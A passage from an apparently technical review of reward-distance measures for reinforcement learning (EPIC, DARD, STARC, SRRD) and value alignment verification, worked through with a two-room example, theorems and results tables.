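[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γm − Φ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − γ[γm − m] = 0

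Everything cancels, so R and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

In the two rooms, take both distributions to be uniform. Under the trip reward, a step from X earns 0.5 on average, a step from Y earns 0, and a step from a random room earns 0.25. With γ = 0.5, the canonical reward for moving from X to Y is

1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

The same calculation for every step gives:

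| Step | Trip reward, canonical | Shaped trip reward, canonical | Stay reward, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| X to Y | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Y to X | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Stay in Y | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.625 |

The next stage removes scale. EPIC calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, which is the same whatever positive number multiplies either of them. The correlation runs over a coverage distribution, the set of steps, with weights, on which the comparison is to be made. A last formula turns it into a distance:

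D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 between perfectly correlated rewards and 1 between perfectly opposed ones. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, not 0.5.

With equal weight on all four steps, the correlation between the trip reward and the stay reward is

ρ = −0.0625 / √(0.3125 × 0.8125) ≈ −0.12

and the distance is about 0.75. The two rewards are therefore slightly further apart than a pair with nothing in common. Since the dynamics do not enter the calculation, the answer is the same with the door locked or open. A designer who had both rewards written down would have learned of the difference before anyone fitted a handle.

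Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC is half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards, once each has been canonicalised and scaled to the same size. *STARC* notes that this holds only if the coverage distribution matches the one used for canonicalisation, and that some of EPIC's theory fails if they differ. The two distributions match in the two-room calculation but not in the experiments below, where the coverage consists of steps an agent could take while the canonicalisation also averages over impossible ones.

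### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues' main theorem limits the regret from using the wrong reward. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B. Then, in an environment with finitely many states and actions,

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

Here J_A is the expected return under R_A, and ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of R_A's rewards, a measure of their typical size. K describes how well the coverage distribution fits the two policies. It must be large enough that, at every moment, each policy's probability of taking a given step is at most K times that step's weight in the coverage distribution. If either policy might take a step with zero weight, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

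The factor of 16 is the product of factors from three parts of the proof. Comparing two policies under two rewards contributes a factor of 2, going from EPIC to an average difference between rewards contributes another 2, and undoing the canonicalisation and scaling contributes up to 4.

The bound holds under any dynamics, including those of an unseen environment, provided the coverage distribution includes the steps that the optimal policies would take there. The rollout method can measure regret only in the environment where it is run. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that change smoothly in continuous spaces, replacing K with a measure of how far the policies' steps lie from the coverage distribution.

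The bound is numerically loose. The two rooms have eight combinations of state, action and next state, so K is 8 under uniform coverage. The trip reward has a typical size of 0.5, which makes the bound 128 times the distance, or 96. The actual loss from following the stay reward's policy in the open rooms is 1/3, and no policy there could lose more than 4/3. The bound is therefore informative only at distances below about 0.01, where it drops below 4/3. The theorem does establish that regret falls to zero as the distance does.

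A large distance does not guarantee high regret. If an environment moved the agent to a random state whatever it did, all policies would earn the same return and regret would always be zero, however different the rewards. A large distance therefore indicates that two rewards could lead to different behaviour, but they may not, as the locked door example shows.

### Tests in a grid and a maze

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on rewards they had designed by hand. In a grid of nine squares, they compared a reward called Path with one called Cliff. The two have the same optimal policy when every move goes as intended, so the rollout method could easily fail to distinguish them. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters if the floor is slippery. The best policy for Cliff then goes along the top row, despite a penalty of 1, because an agent in the middle row could slip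 into squares with a penalty of 4.

The more demanding test was PointMaze, in which a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by four methods. Regression fitted a reward function to the true reward for each step. Preference learning used comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. Two versions of adversarial IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations. In one, the reward depended only on the state, and in the other it also depended on the action.

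They measured each reward's distance from the true one using three coverage distributions: steps from a policy that acted at random, steps from an expert, and steps from a mixture that kept switching between the two. They also trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows returns under the true reward, where values nearer zero are better.

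| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return in original maze | Return with wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference learning | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
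| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Training on the rewards close to the true one produced good policies, even in the maze with the moved wall, where a policy from the original maze would run into the wall. Training on the distant rewards produced bad policies. The adversarial reward that depended on actions had a distance above 0.71, the threshold beyond which a reward is negatively correlated with the true one.

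The comparison gave regression and preference learning an advantage over adversarial IRL. Regression was trained on the true reward of every step in its data, and preference learning on simulated judgements based on the true reward. Adversarial IRL had only demonstrations, which provide much less information about the reward.

The adversarial results also show how a rollout test can go wrong. Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside its reward, and those original policies did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed, so judging the rewards by the original policies would have missed the problem. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps the original policies took but not on the different steps a new policy takes early in training.

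In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this a relearning failure. They also produced it with rewards learned from preferences. Its severity could depend on the reward model's design and the trajectories it was trained on. They recommend retraining as a regular part of evaluation.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) followed that advice. New policies trained on its repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. But in the blood-sugar task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so a reward that passes a retraining test can still fail under more optimisation.

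### A reward built to defeat the measure

Gleave and colleagues also looked for a case where their own distance fails. They designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere in PointMaze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, about as bad as that of policies trained on the worst adversarial reward.

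| Coverage distribution | Distance from Mirage to the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 0.017 |
| Expert steps | less than 0.001 |
| Mixture | 0.397 |

On random steps, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the reward learned by regression does, and on expert steps it looks perfect. A random policy seldom gets round the wall to the spot where Mirage is wrong, and an expert has no reason to go there. The mixture of the two policies reveals the error because its expert phases take it past the wall and its random phases take it off the direct path.

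Gleave and colleagues argue that every method that treats a reward as a black box, including the rollout method, is limited to the steps it visits. That is true, but the methods visit different steps. Training steers a policy towards high rewards, so it tends to reach the kind of error that Mirage contains. A fixed sample of steps may miss that error unless someone has chosen the sample well.

They advise covering all the steps that could plausibly occur. Coverage that is too broad wastes weight on impossible steps, such as jumps across the maze, though this did little harm in this test. The four learned rewards stayed in the same order even when they drew states and next states independently.

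Coverage that was too narrow distorted the distances more. Confining a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal moved the regression reward from the closest of the four to a distance of 0.705, about what an unrelated reward would get. Mirage looked nearly perfect under that coverage too.

### Two simpler measures

No established distance existed for comparison, so Gleave and colleagues devised two baselines.

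Episode return correlation totals the reward in each of many episodes under both reward functions, correlates the two lists of returns, and converts the correlation to a distance with the same formula as EPIC. It takes little compute and is easy to program. In the locked-door example, it would wrongly put the trip and stay rewards at distance zero, because their returns from X are always equal.

Potential shaping also distorts this measure if episodes can start in different states. Suppose the mover is equally likely to start in X or Y, and someone adds a potential of 100 on Y to both rewards. Every return from Y drops by about 100 under both, so the starting room accounts for almost all the variation in returns and the distance falls almost to zero. If the potential on Y were 100 for one reward and −100 for the other, the distance would be almost 1.

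In a task where a point moves along a line from a random start, the episode return correlation baseline gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. For a simulated one-legged robot, however, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflips, regardless of direction, whereas episode return correlation gave a lower distance when both rewards favoured moving in the same direction.

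The other baseline, nearest point in the equivalence class, also uses subtraction, but it takes the smallest difference between R_B and any shaped and rescaled version of R_A. It then divides this by the smallest difference between R_B and any shaped version of a zero reward, so that the result doesn't depend on R_B's scale.

The distance can depend on which reward comes first. Suppose there are two states that an agent can never leave, and one reward gives 0 in the first and 2 in the second, while the other gives 1 in both. If there is no discounting and differences are measured by their average absolute value, the distance is 0.5 in one order and 1 in the other.

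The search is the bigger problem. Except in small environments, it requires gradient descent over possible potentials, which may not find the best match. For the same equivalent pair on the line, the method gave a distance of 0.58. In PointMaze, some of its distances were above 2, although in theory they cannot exceed 1.

It was also slow, taking more than eight hours for 25 comparisons on the line, while training policies would have taken about four. A rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds and gave much more precise answers.

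Both baselines depended more than EPIC on the choice of coverage. Measured by the nearest-point method, the state-only adversarial reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was on random steps, but only twice as far on expert steps. The same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 with episode return correlation, and from about 8 to 5 with EPIC.

### When steps are missing from the sample

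Gleave and colleagues could look up the reward for any step, including steps an agent could not take. Researchers often have only a record of the steps an agent took and the reward for each. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that such a record may contain only a small fraction of the steps EPIC needs. For example, a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of starting square, action and next square, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will produce fewer than 400 of them.

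The gaps prevent the canonicalisation from cancelling shaping. Each average in the formula is a sum of rewards divided by the number of steps that should be in it, so when steps are missing, the divisor is too large.

In the two-room example, suppose the record comes from behind the locked door, so it has no entry for moving from Y to X, and the calculation counts that reward as zero. This doesn't change the plain trip reward, which is zero for that move anyway, but the shaped trip reward should be −2. Comparing the two rewards over the three remaining steps gives a distance of 0.24, although they are equivalent and their distance should be zero.

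Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the error in an example with eight states. They gave every step a reward of 1, added random potential shaping, and calculated one canonical reward 1,000 times. The result should always have been zero, and it was when no steps were missing. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing. These errors are larger than the reward of 1 per step, but the test was severe because the potentials could be as large as 20.

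A learned reward in the form of a neural network returns a number for any step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates the network on steps unlike any in its training data, where its outputs are unreliable.

### Does a smaller distance mean a better policy?

Researchers now commonly use EPIC to score learned rewards when the true reward is known. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances like EPIC because they don't require training a policy, and it treats reward models with lower distances as better. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used EPIC to evaluate rewards from models that interpret images and text. Fine-tuning brought these rewards closer to the true one in every environment tested, and policies trained on the resulting rewards also learned faster.

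Published distances need careful reading because the scale is not intuitive. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) compares rewards learned from video for four simulated robot-arm tasks. Its own method had the lowest distance on every task, between 0.47 and 0.54, but those distances correspond to correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.6 with the hand-written reward. One of the other methods had distances between 0.70 and 0.71 on all four tasks, which means its rewards had almost no correlation with the hand-written reward.

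In PointMaze, distance predicted how well the learned rewards would train a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such link in a larger test. It studied four methods that improve a reward over several rounds, on ten robot-arm tasks and four simulated movement tasks. The trained policies got better from round to round, but the rewards did not get closer to the reference reward. The correlation between distance and the policies' scores was −0.08 across the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 across the movement tasks, but it ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 on individual tasks.

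These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees good policies only when the distance is small. At larger distances, a reward may still lead to much the same behaviour as the reference, and may even be easier to learn from. The choice of coverage could also have affected the results. The distances used 1,024 steps from already competent policies, and the expert steps in PointMaze showed that such a sample can provide little information about the places a learner visits before it becomes competent.

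## Reward distances that take the environment into account

With the door locked, the trip reward and the stay reward rank all the policies available to the mover in the same order. EPIC, with equal weight on every step, still puts them 0.75 apart because its calculation ignores the dynamics. That figure is a useful warning if someone might fit a handle to Y's side of the door, but otherwise it is an error that would lead a researcher who trusted it to reject a harmless learned reward. Later distances use the dynamics, so their values can differ depending on whether the door is locked.

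### Leaving out impossible steps

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, aims to compare learned rewards without using the impossible steps that EPIC evaluates them on, such as a home robot teleporting across a room.

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws its steps from a model of the dynamics instead:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

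Here S′ is a state that a random action could lead to from s, and S″ is one that a random action could lead to from s′. As in EPIC, potential shaping cancels, and the correlation between the two canonical rewards gives the distance.

The last term pairs S′ with S″. These states usually lie close together, but the step from S′ to S″ may be impossible. In the two rooms, with the door locked and equal weight on the three possible steps, DARD gives a distance of 0.15 between the trip and stay rewards. The distance should be 0, though EPIC gives 0.65 on the same steps. DARD's error arises because, when the mover waits in X, S′ can be Y and S″ can be X, so the average still includes the reward for moving from Y to X. With the door open, every step is possible, and DARD and EPIC both give 0.75.

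Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD and EPIC in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One of their hand-made rewards matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible step and returned random noise on impossible ones, which no policy could encounter. DARD gave a distance of 0 between this reward and the true reward in both environments, while EPIC gave 0.64 in Bouncing Balls and 0.53 in Reacher on steps from a random policy.

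Learned rewards showed the same problem. The table gives distances from the true reward on random steps.

| Environment | Learned from | DARD | EPIC | Return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

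Policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. So EPIC made two good rewards in Bouncing Balls look almost unrelated to the true one, and in Reacher it put the worse reward closer. When the researchers trained a network on shuffled steps like those EPIC uses, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell to 0.014, which suggests that the impossible steps had caused the large distance. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly in Reacher, but a gap of 0.014 gives little indication that a policy trained on one would earn less than half as much as a policy trained on the other.

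DARD needs a model of the dynamics. A learned model mostly gave similar distances, but if a model of driving never predicts a collision, two rewards that differ only on collisions may look the same, unless the coverage distribution includes some collisions. DARD also does badly when time steps are short, because the steps it compares then all have nearly the same reward, and most of the measured difference is noise. In PointMaze, a regression reward had an EPIC distance of 0.015 from the true reward but a DARD distance of 0.195. Making each time step five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

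Wulfe and colleagues accept that the impossible steps protect EPIC against changes in the dynamics, and they recommend DARD where the dynamics are unlikely to change between training and use.

### How STARC works

DARD removes potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, which also leaves the policy ordering unchanged. In *STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances that removes both. A member of the family has a canonicalisation function c, a norm n that measures the size of a reward, and a metric m:

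s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

Dividing by the norm removes positive scaling. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.

The simplest choice of c is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), which uses the value function of any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)]

Averaging over the next state S′ removes S′-redistribution. The two value terms remove shaping, because shaping with a potential Φ lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s). The result is the advantage of action a under π, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

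Let π choose between waiting and crossing at random. With the door locked, V(X) is 2/3 under both rewards, and V(Y) is 0 under the trip reward and 2 under the stay reward. With the door open, the values are 0.75 and 0.25 under the trip reward, and the other way round under the stay reward. The canonical rewards are then:

| State and action | Trip, locked | Stay, locked | Trip, open | Stay, open |
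|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in X | −1/3 | −1/3 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Cross from X | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Wait in Y | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Cross from Y | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.625 |

The two locked columns are identical, so the distance between them is 0. For the open door, we use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, both to scale the rewards and to measure the distance between them. The columns have norms of 0.56 and 0.90, and after dividing each column by its norm, they are 1.50 apart. This version of the distance ranges from 0 to 2. EPIC's formula halves it, which gives 0.75.

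*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses another distance from this family. It applies the canonicalisation that makes each reward as small as possible and halves the resulting distance, which gives 0.78 for the open rooms. On this scale, the formula in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives a typical distance between unrelated rewards of √2/2, or about 0.71, the same as EPIC's, although the paper describes it as 0.5.

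### Sound and complete distances

A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss. In symbols, there must be a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left-hand side is the return under R₁ that an agent loses by switching from π₁ to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as high. Dividing by the bracket on the right gives this loss as a fraction of the range of returns possible under R₁.

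A distance is complete if a large value guarantees that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Two rewards that are both indifferent between all policies must also have a distance of zero.

This definition of loss is stricter than one that compares only the best policies. In the open rooms, going back and forth and never leaving X both earn 0 under the stay reward, so a robot with that reward might switch from the first to the second. Under the trip reward, the switch loses 4/3, all there was to gain, although the regret between the two rewards' best policies is only 1/3. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

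They prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions. To see why, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each step, giving later steps less weight. J is then the sum of each count times its reward, and each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of achievable counts. The worst possible loss depends on the angle between the directions of the two rewards being compared, and every STARC distance rises and falls with that angle.

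There is also essentially only one such distance. Write w for the worst possible loss as a share of the range. If d is complete and d′ is sound, then

L · d ≤ w ≤ U′ · d′

so d is at most U′/L times d′. If d is also sound and d′ complete, the same argument works with the two swapped, so any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment and can be far from 1, so two STARC distances may still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one.

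### Where EPIC goes wrong

EPIC is not sound in this sense. Suppose the trip reward and its negative both include an extra 1,000 for moving from Y to X. The locked door makes that move impossible, so crossing is the best thing to do under one reward and the worst under the other. Yet their EPIC distance is below 0.001, because the shared 1,000 is so much larger than the values on which they differ. A larger number would bring the distance as close to zero as we like, and the loss would still be total, so no constant U can work.

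This does not contradict Gleave and colleagues' theorem, because its bound grows with the typical size of the rewards. Here that size is about 500, while no policy can gain or lose more than 1. Skalse and colleagues argue that it is better to compare a loss with the range of returns, since a loss matters in proportion to what the agent could have had. They are clearly right about the locked rooms. But if someone fitted the handle, the mover would go back and forth to collect the 1,000 under both rewards, and EPIC's tiny distance would be a good guide to how similar the resulting behaviour is.

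EPIC is not complete either, and in the following example possible changes in the environment don't justify the distance it gives. Suppose the door in X sometimes sticks and the mover gets a reward only for trying to cross from X. One reward function gives 1 when the door sticks and 0.1 when it opens, and the other gives 0.1 when it sticks and 1 when it opens. Every attempt earns something positive on average and nothing else earns anything, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way however often the door sticks, and whether or not Y has a handle. With uniform coverage, EPIC puts them 0.74 apart. That is almost the same as the distance between the trip and stay rewards, where the warning is real, so a researcher cannot tell from the distance alone which case they are in.

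Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a limit on regret for DARD. Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's canonical form need not be a shaped version of the original reward, so the two may rank policies differently. They also prove that DARD is not complete in some environments. Their proof uses two rewards that differ only on impossible steps, as the trip and stay rewards do behind the locked door once we allow for shaping.

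### Do the theorems show up in practice?

Skalse and colleagues tested how well each distance correlated with the regret between two rewards' best policies. They generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, created several random rewards for each, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL and the L2 norm | 0.856 |
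| STARC with VAL and the L1 norm | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. The researchers tested 223 measures that combined different canonicalisations, norms and metrics. With the same norm and metric, VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 cases. But the choice of norm could matter more than the choice of canonicalisation. One combination cut the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation from 0.778 to 0.052.

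The test favours STARC in one respect, because it measured regret under the same dynamics that STARC had used, whereas EPIC was designed to work without knowing the dynamics. Even so, EPIC's results were fairly close to STARC's. A fair test of EPIC's purpose would measure regret after the dynamics had changed, which this experiment did not do.

A second experiment used Reacher, where the states are continuous and the researchers had to estimate everything from samples. They used VAL and the L2 norm to measure how far four rewards were from the true one.

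| Reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0. Its estimate of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.6 between two equivalent rewards. Noise probably weakens every correlation, which pulls all the distances towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always adds to the estimate, but that doesn't explain why the last distance, which should be 2, came out too low. A researcher could still use such estimates to choose between candidate rewards, but couldn't expect a useful limit on regret from putting them into the soundness bound.

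VAL also takes more computation, because it requires estimating a value function. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid. The objection is partly valid, but π does not have to be a good policy. It can act at random, so the calculation cannot fail in the way that a search for the best policy can. Skalse and colleagues add that the value function can even come from a different environment, chosen to make the function easy to compute.

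### When only a record of steps is available

Both VAL and DARD need to look up rewards for steps of the researcher's choosing. Nyanhongo and colleagues designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for cases where all anyone has is a record of some steps and their rewards. Its canonical reward is R(s, a, s′) plus the average of

γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)

+ γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)

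S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s, respectively, in the record. S₃ contains every state in which a recorded step begins, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first line resembles EPIC's formula but uses states that actually followed one another. Because the sets of states differ, the first line alone would leave some shaping, which the second line cancels. Only the last two terms rely on steps that the record may well lack, and even those overlap with steps it is likely to contain.

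The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the shaping that remains when steps are missing, as a share of the largest value the formula could produce. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. SRRD's bound is half of DARD's only because its formula has eight terms rather than four, which doubles the largest possible value. The bound on the remaining shaping itself is 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD.

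The experiments are better evidence. In a 400-square grid and a version of Bouncing Balls of the same size, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the true distance was 0. SRRD's estimates approached 0 with fewer recorded steps than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the recorded steps always covered less than 10 per cent of the conceivable ones, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation without canonicalisation.

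They then used the distances to identify agents. A classifier took a reward that IRL had inferred from an agent's behaviour, or one that the researchers had written, and guessed which agent it belonged to by finding the most similar labelled rewards. The tests covered seven settings, including the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four sources of rewards in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II's own game scores, the classifier was right 76.5 per cent of the time using SRRD, 69.5 using DARD and 67.4 using EPIC. SRRD's advantage was clearest for rewards that IRL had not produced, and in some settings the researchers had added shaping to these. The tests did not measure how well the distances predict regret, and Nyanhongo and colleagues left out STARC because of the computation it requires,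 so the results do not show which distance best predicts what a robot will lose.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) applies a simplified version of EPIC to recorded steps. This version is for rewards that depend only on the state, and it reduces to a correlation between predicted and true rewards. The paper computes the distance separately for each trajectory and then averages the results, so a model could score perfectly and still rate a bad trajectory above a good one.

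### One environment or many?

STARC's guarantee is tight, but it holds for one set of dynamics. A designer who knows where the robot will work, as with a factory arm bolted to the floor, can use the dynamics of that place, even if the robot learned its reward somewhere else. If there are a few possible environments, the designer can calculate the distance in each and keep the largest. For the two rooms, the distance is 0 with the door locked and 1.50 with it open, so the trip reward would fail the check if the designer considered that the door might be open.

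A household robot will meet changes that are not on the list. EPIC's bound covers those too, and Skalse and colleagues extended it from the best policies to any pair of policies. Covering unlisted changes makes the bound looser and causes false alarms like the one about the sticking door. A large EPIC distance is therefore a good reason to look for an environment where the two rewards lead to different behaviour, and we can then use STARC to check any environments we find.

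Both distances use the discount factor γ to remove shaping, so neither accounts for a change in the robot's discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the EPIC distance between the trip reward and its shaped version is 0, but a robot with a discount factor of 0.2 would behave differently under the two rewards. Recalculating with γ = 0.2 raises the EPIC distance to 0.21.

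## Measuring the gap when the human's reward is not written down

EPIC and STARC need both reward functions as input. A computer can usually evaluate the robot's reward at any step, but a person who likes being in Y has no written reward function to supply. People can still answer questions, rank pieces of behaviour and demonstrate tasks, and several measures of the gap between a human reward and a robot reward need nothing more from the person. The main weakness of these measures is that poorly chosen questions can miss a difference. For example, if every question is about the locked rooms, a person with the stay reward and a robot with the trip reward will agree on all of them.

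### Similar weights, different behaviour

Researchers often try out a reward-learning method on simulated people first, because they can then choose the true reward themselves. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review how researchers in human-robot interaction score the results. Most of this work treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and uses one of two kinds of measure. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights w′ with the person's weights w, for example by the cosine of the angle between them:

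alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

Reward-based measures, which include regret, let the robot plan with the learned weights and calculate how much reward the person would give the result.

In one of their examples, a robot drives to a goal along a curved path and trades the length of the path against how jerky the ride is. The person gives both features a weight of 0.5. One estimate gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, another gives 0.6 and 0.4, and both have an alignment of 0.98. The table shows the reward the person would give each resulting path.

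| Weights the robot plans with | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own (0.5, 0.5) | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| First estimate (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Second estimate (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | −3.39 |

Comparing the two estimates by alignment does not show which is better. Comparing them by reward favours the first estimate for one goal and the second for the other, so a researcher who tested only one goal could pick the wrong estimate for the next goal.

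Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both problems can be arbitrarily bad. If alignment is even slightly below 1, the loss of reward has no upper limit. A robot that earns nearly all the possible reward in its training task can earn almost none in a test task. To see how often this matters, they drew random pairs of weights for three tasks: navigating among people, simulated driving, and serving drinks with a robot arm. The correlation between alignment and the share of possible reward earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between the shares earned in training and in testing averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for drinks. They didn't run a learning algorithm, so these figures describe random pairs of weights, not the errors of any particular learner.

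Neither kind of measure is available for a real person, because nobody knows the person's weights. A researcher can instead ask the person to choose one trajectory from each of several pairs and count how often the learned reward predicts the choice. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that this score is indirect and depends on which pairs the researcher picks.

### A short test that any robot can take

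Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for questions whose answers prove something. They compare their goal to a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could give to any robot. The tester doesn't need to work out the robot's reward, only whether the robot would do well enough by the human reward. A robot with policy π′ is aligned within a margin ε if

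V⋆(s) − Vπ′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where both values use the human reward. This is regret again, but the robot must keep it below ε from every state, not just on average over the starting states. If ε is zero, the robot must act optimally everywhere.

A few answers can settle this only if they provide information about situations the tester never asked about. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best actions for some reward of its own, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the person and the robot share. Each answer then narrows down the robot's weights, which determine what it does in every other state.

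It isn't enough for the person's best policy to be optimal under the robot reward, because a reward of zero everywhere would meet that condition. Every policy that is optimal under the robot reward must also be optimal under the human reward. To make sure of this, the tester goes through each state s, pairing each best action a with each worse action b. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals when the robot takes a first and then follows the person's best policy. The robot passes if its weights w′ satisfy

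w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

for every such pair. Many of these inequalities follow from the others, and linear programming can find and remove them. This is why the test can be short even in a large environment.

Suppose the door opens from both sides, the person has the stay reward, and the robot's reward gives t for each trip from X to Y and u for each step spent in Y. The person's best policy is to cross to Y and stay there. The comparison in X gives the first inequality below, and the comparison in Y gives the second:

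0.5t + 0.5u > 0

1.5u − 0.5t > 0

The second inequality means that t must be less than 3u. A robot with the trip reward has t = 1 and u = 0, so it fails. If the door were locked, both actions in Y would lead to the same place, so the second inequality would disappear and the same robot would pass.

The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the robot can answer. If it can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can report the reward of individual states, the tester needs at most one question per feature. If it can only choose between trajectories, each choice gives one inequality. In the open rooms, two choices would be enough. The robot would choose whether to cross from X now or one step later, and whether to stay in Y or go to X and come back. Brown and colleagues also needed only two choices for a map of an island, one about reaching the goal without wandering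 and the other about keeping out of the water.

Passing proves the robot is aligned in that environment, but failing doesn't always prove it is misaligned. If the person has two equally good actions and the robot's reward function favours only one of them, the robot may fail the test and still never do anything the person would regret.

If the tester can only watch the robot's actions and cannot assume that it is rational, exact proof is impossible. A robot that chose at random between a right and a wrong action would get ten questions right about once in a thousand attempts, and no finite number of questions would reduce that chance to zero. Brown and colleagues offer rules of thumb for picking the states to ask about. In random grids, the most accurate rule drew on machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples for a learner. It was nearly always right, but it needed more questions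 than a rule that used only the states from the inequalities.

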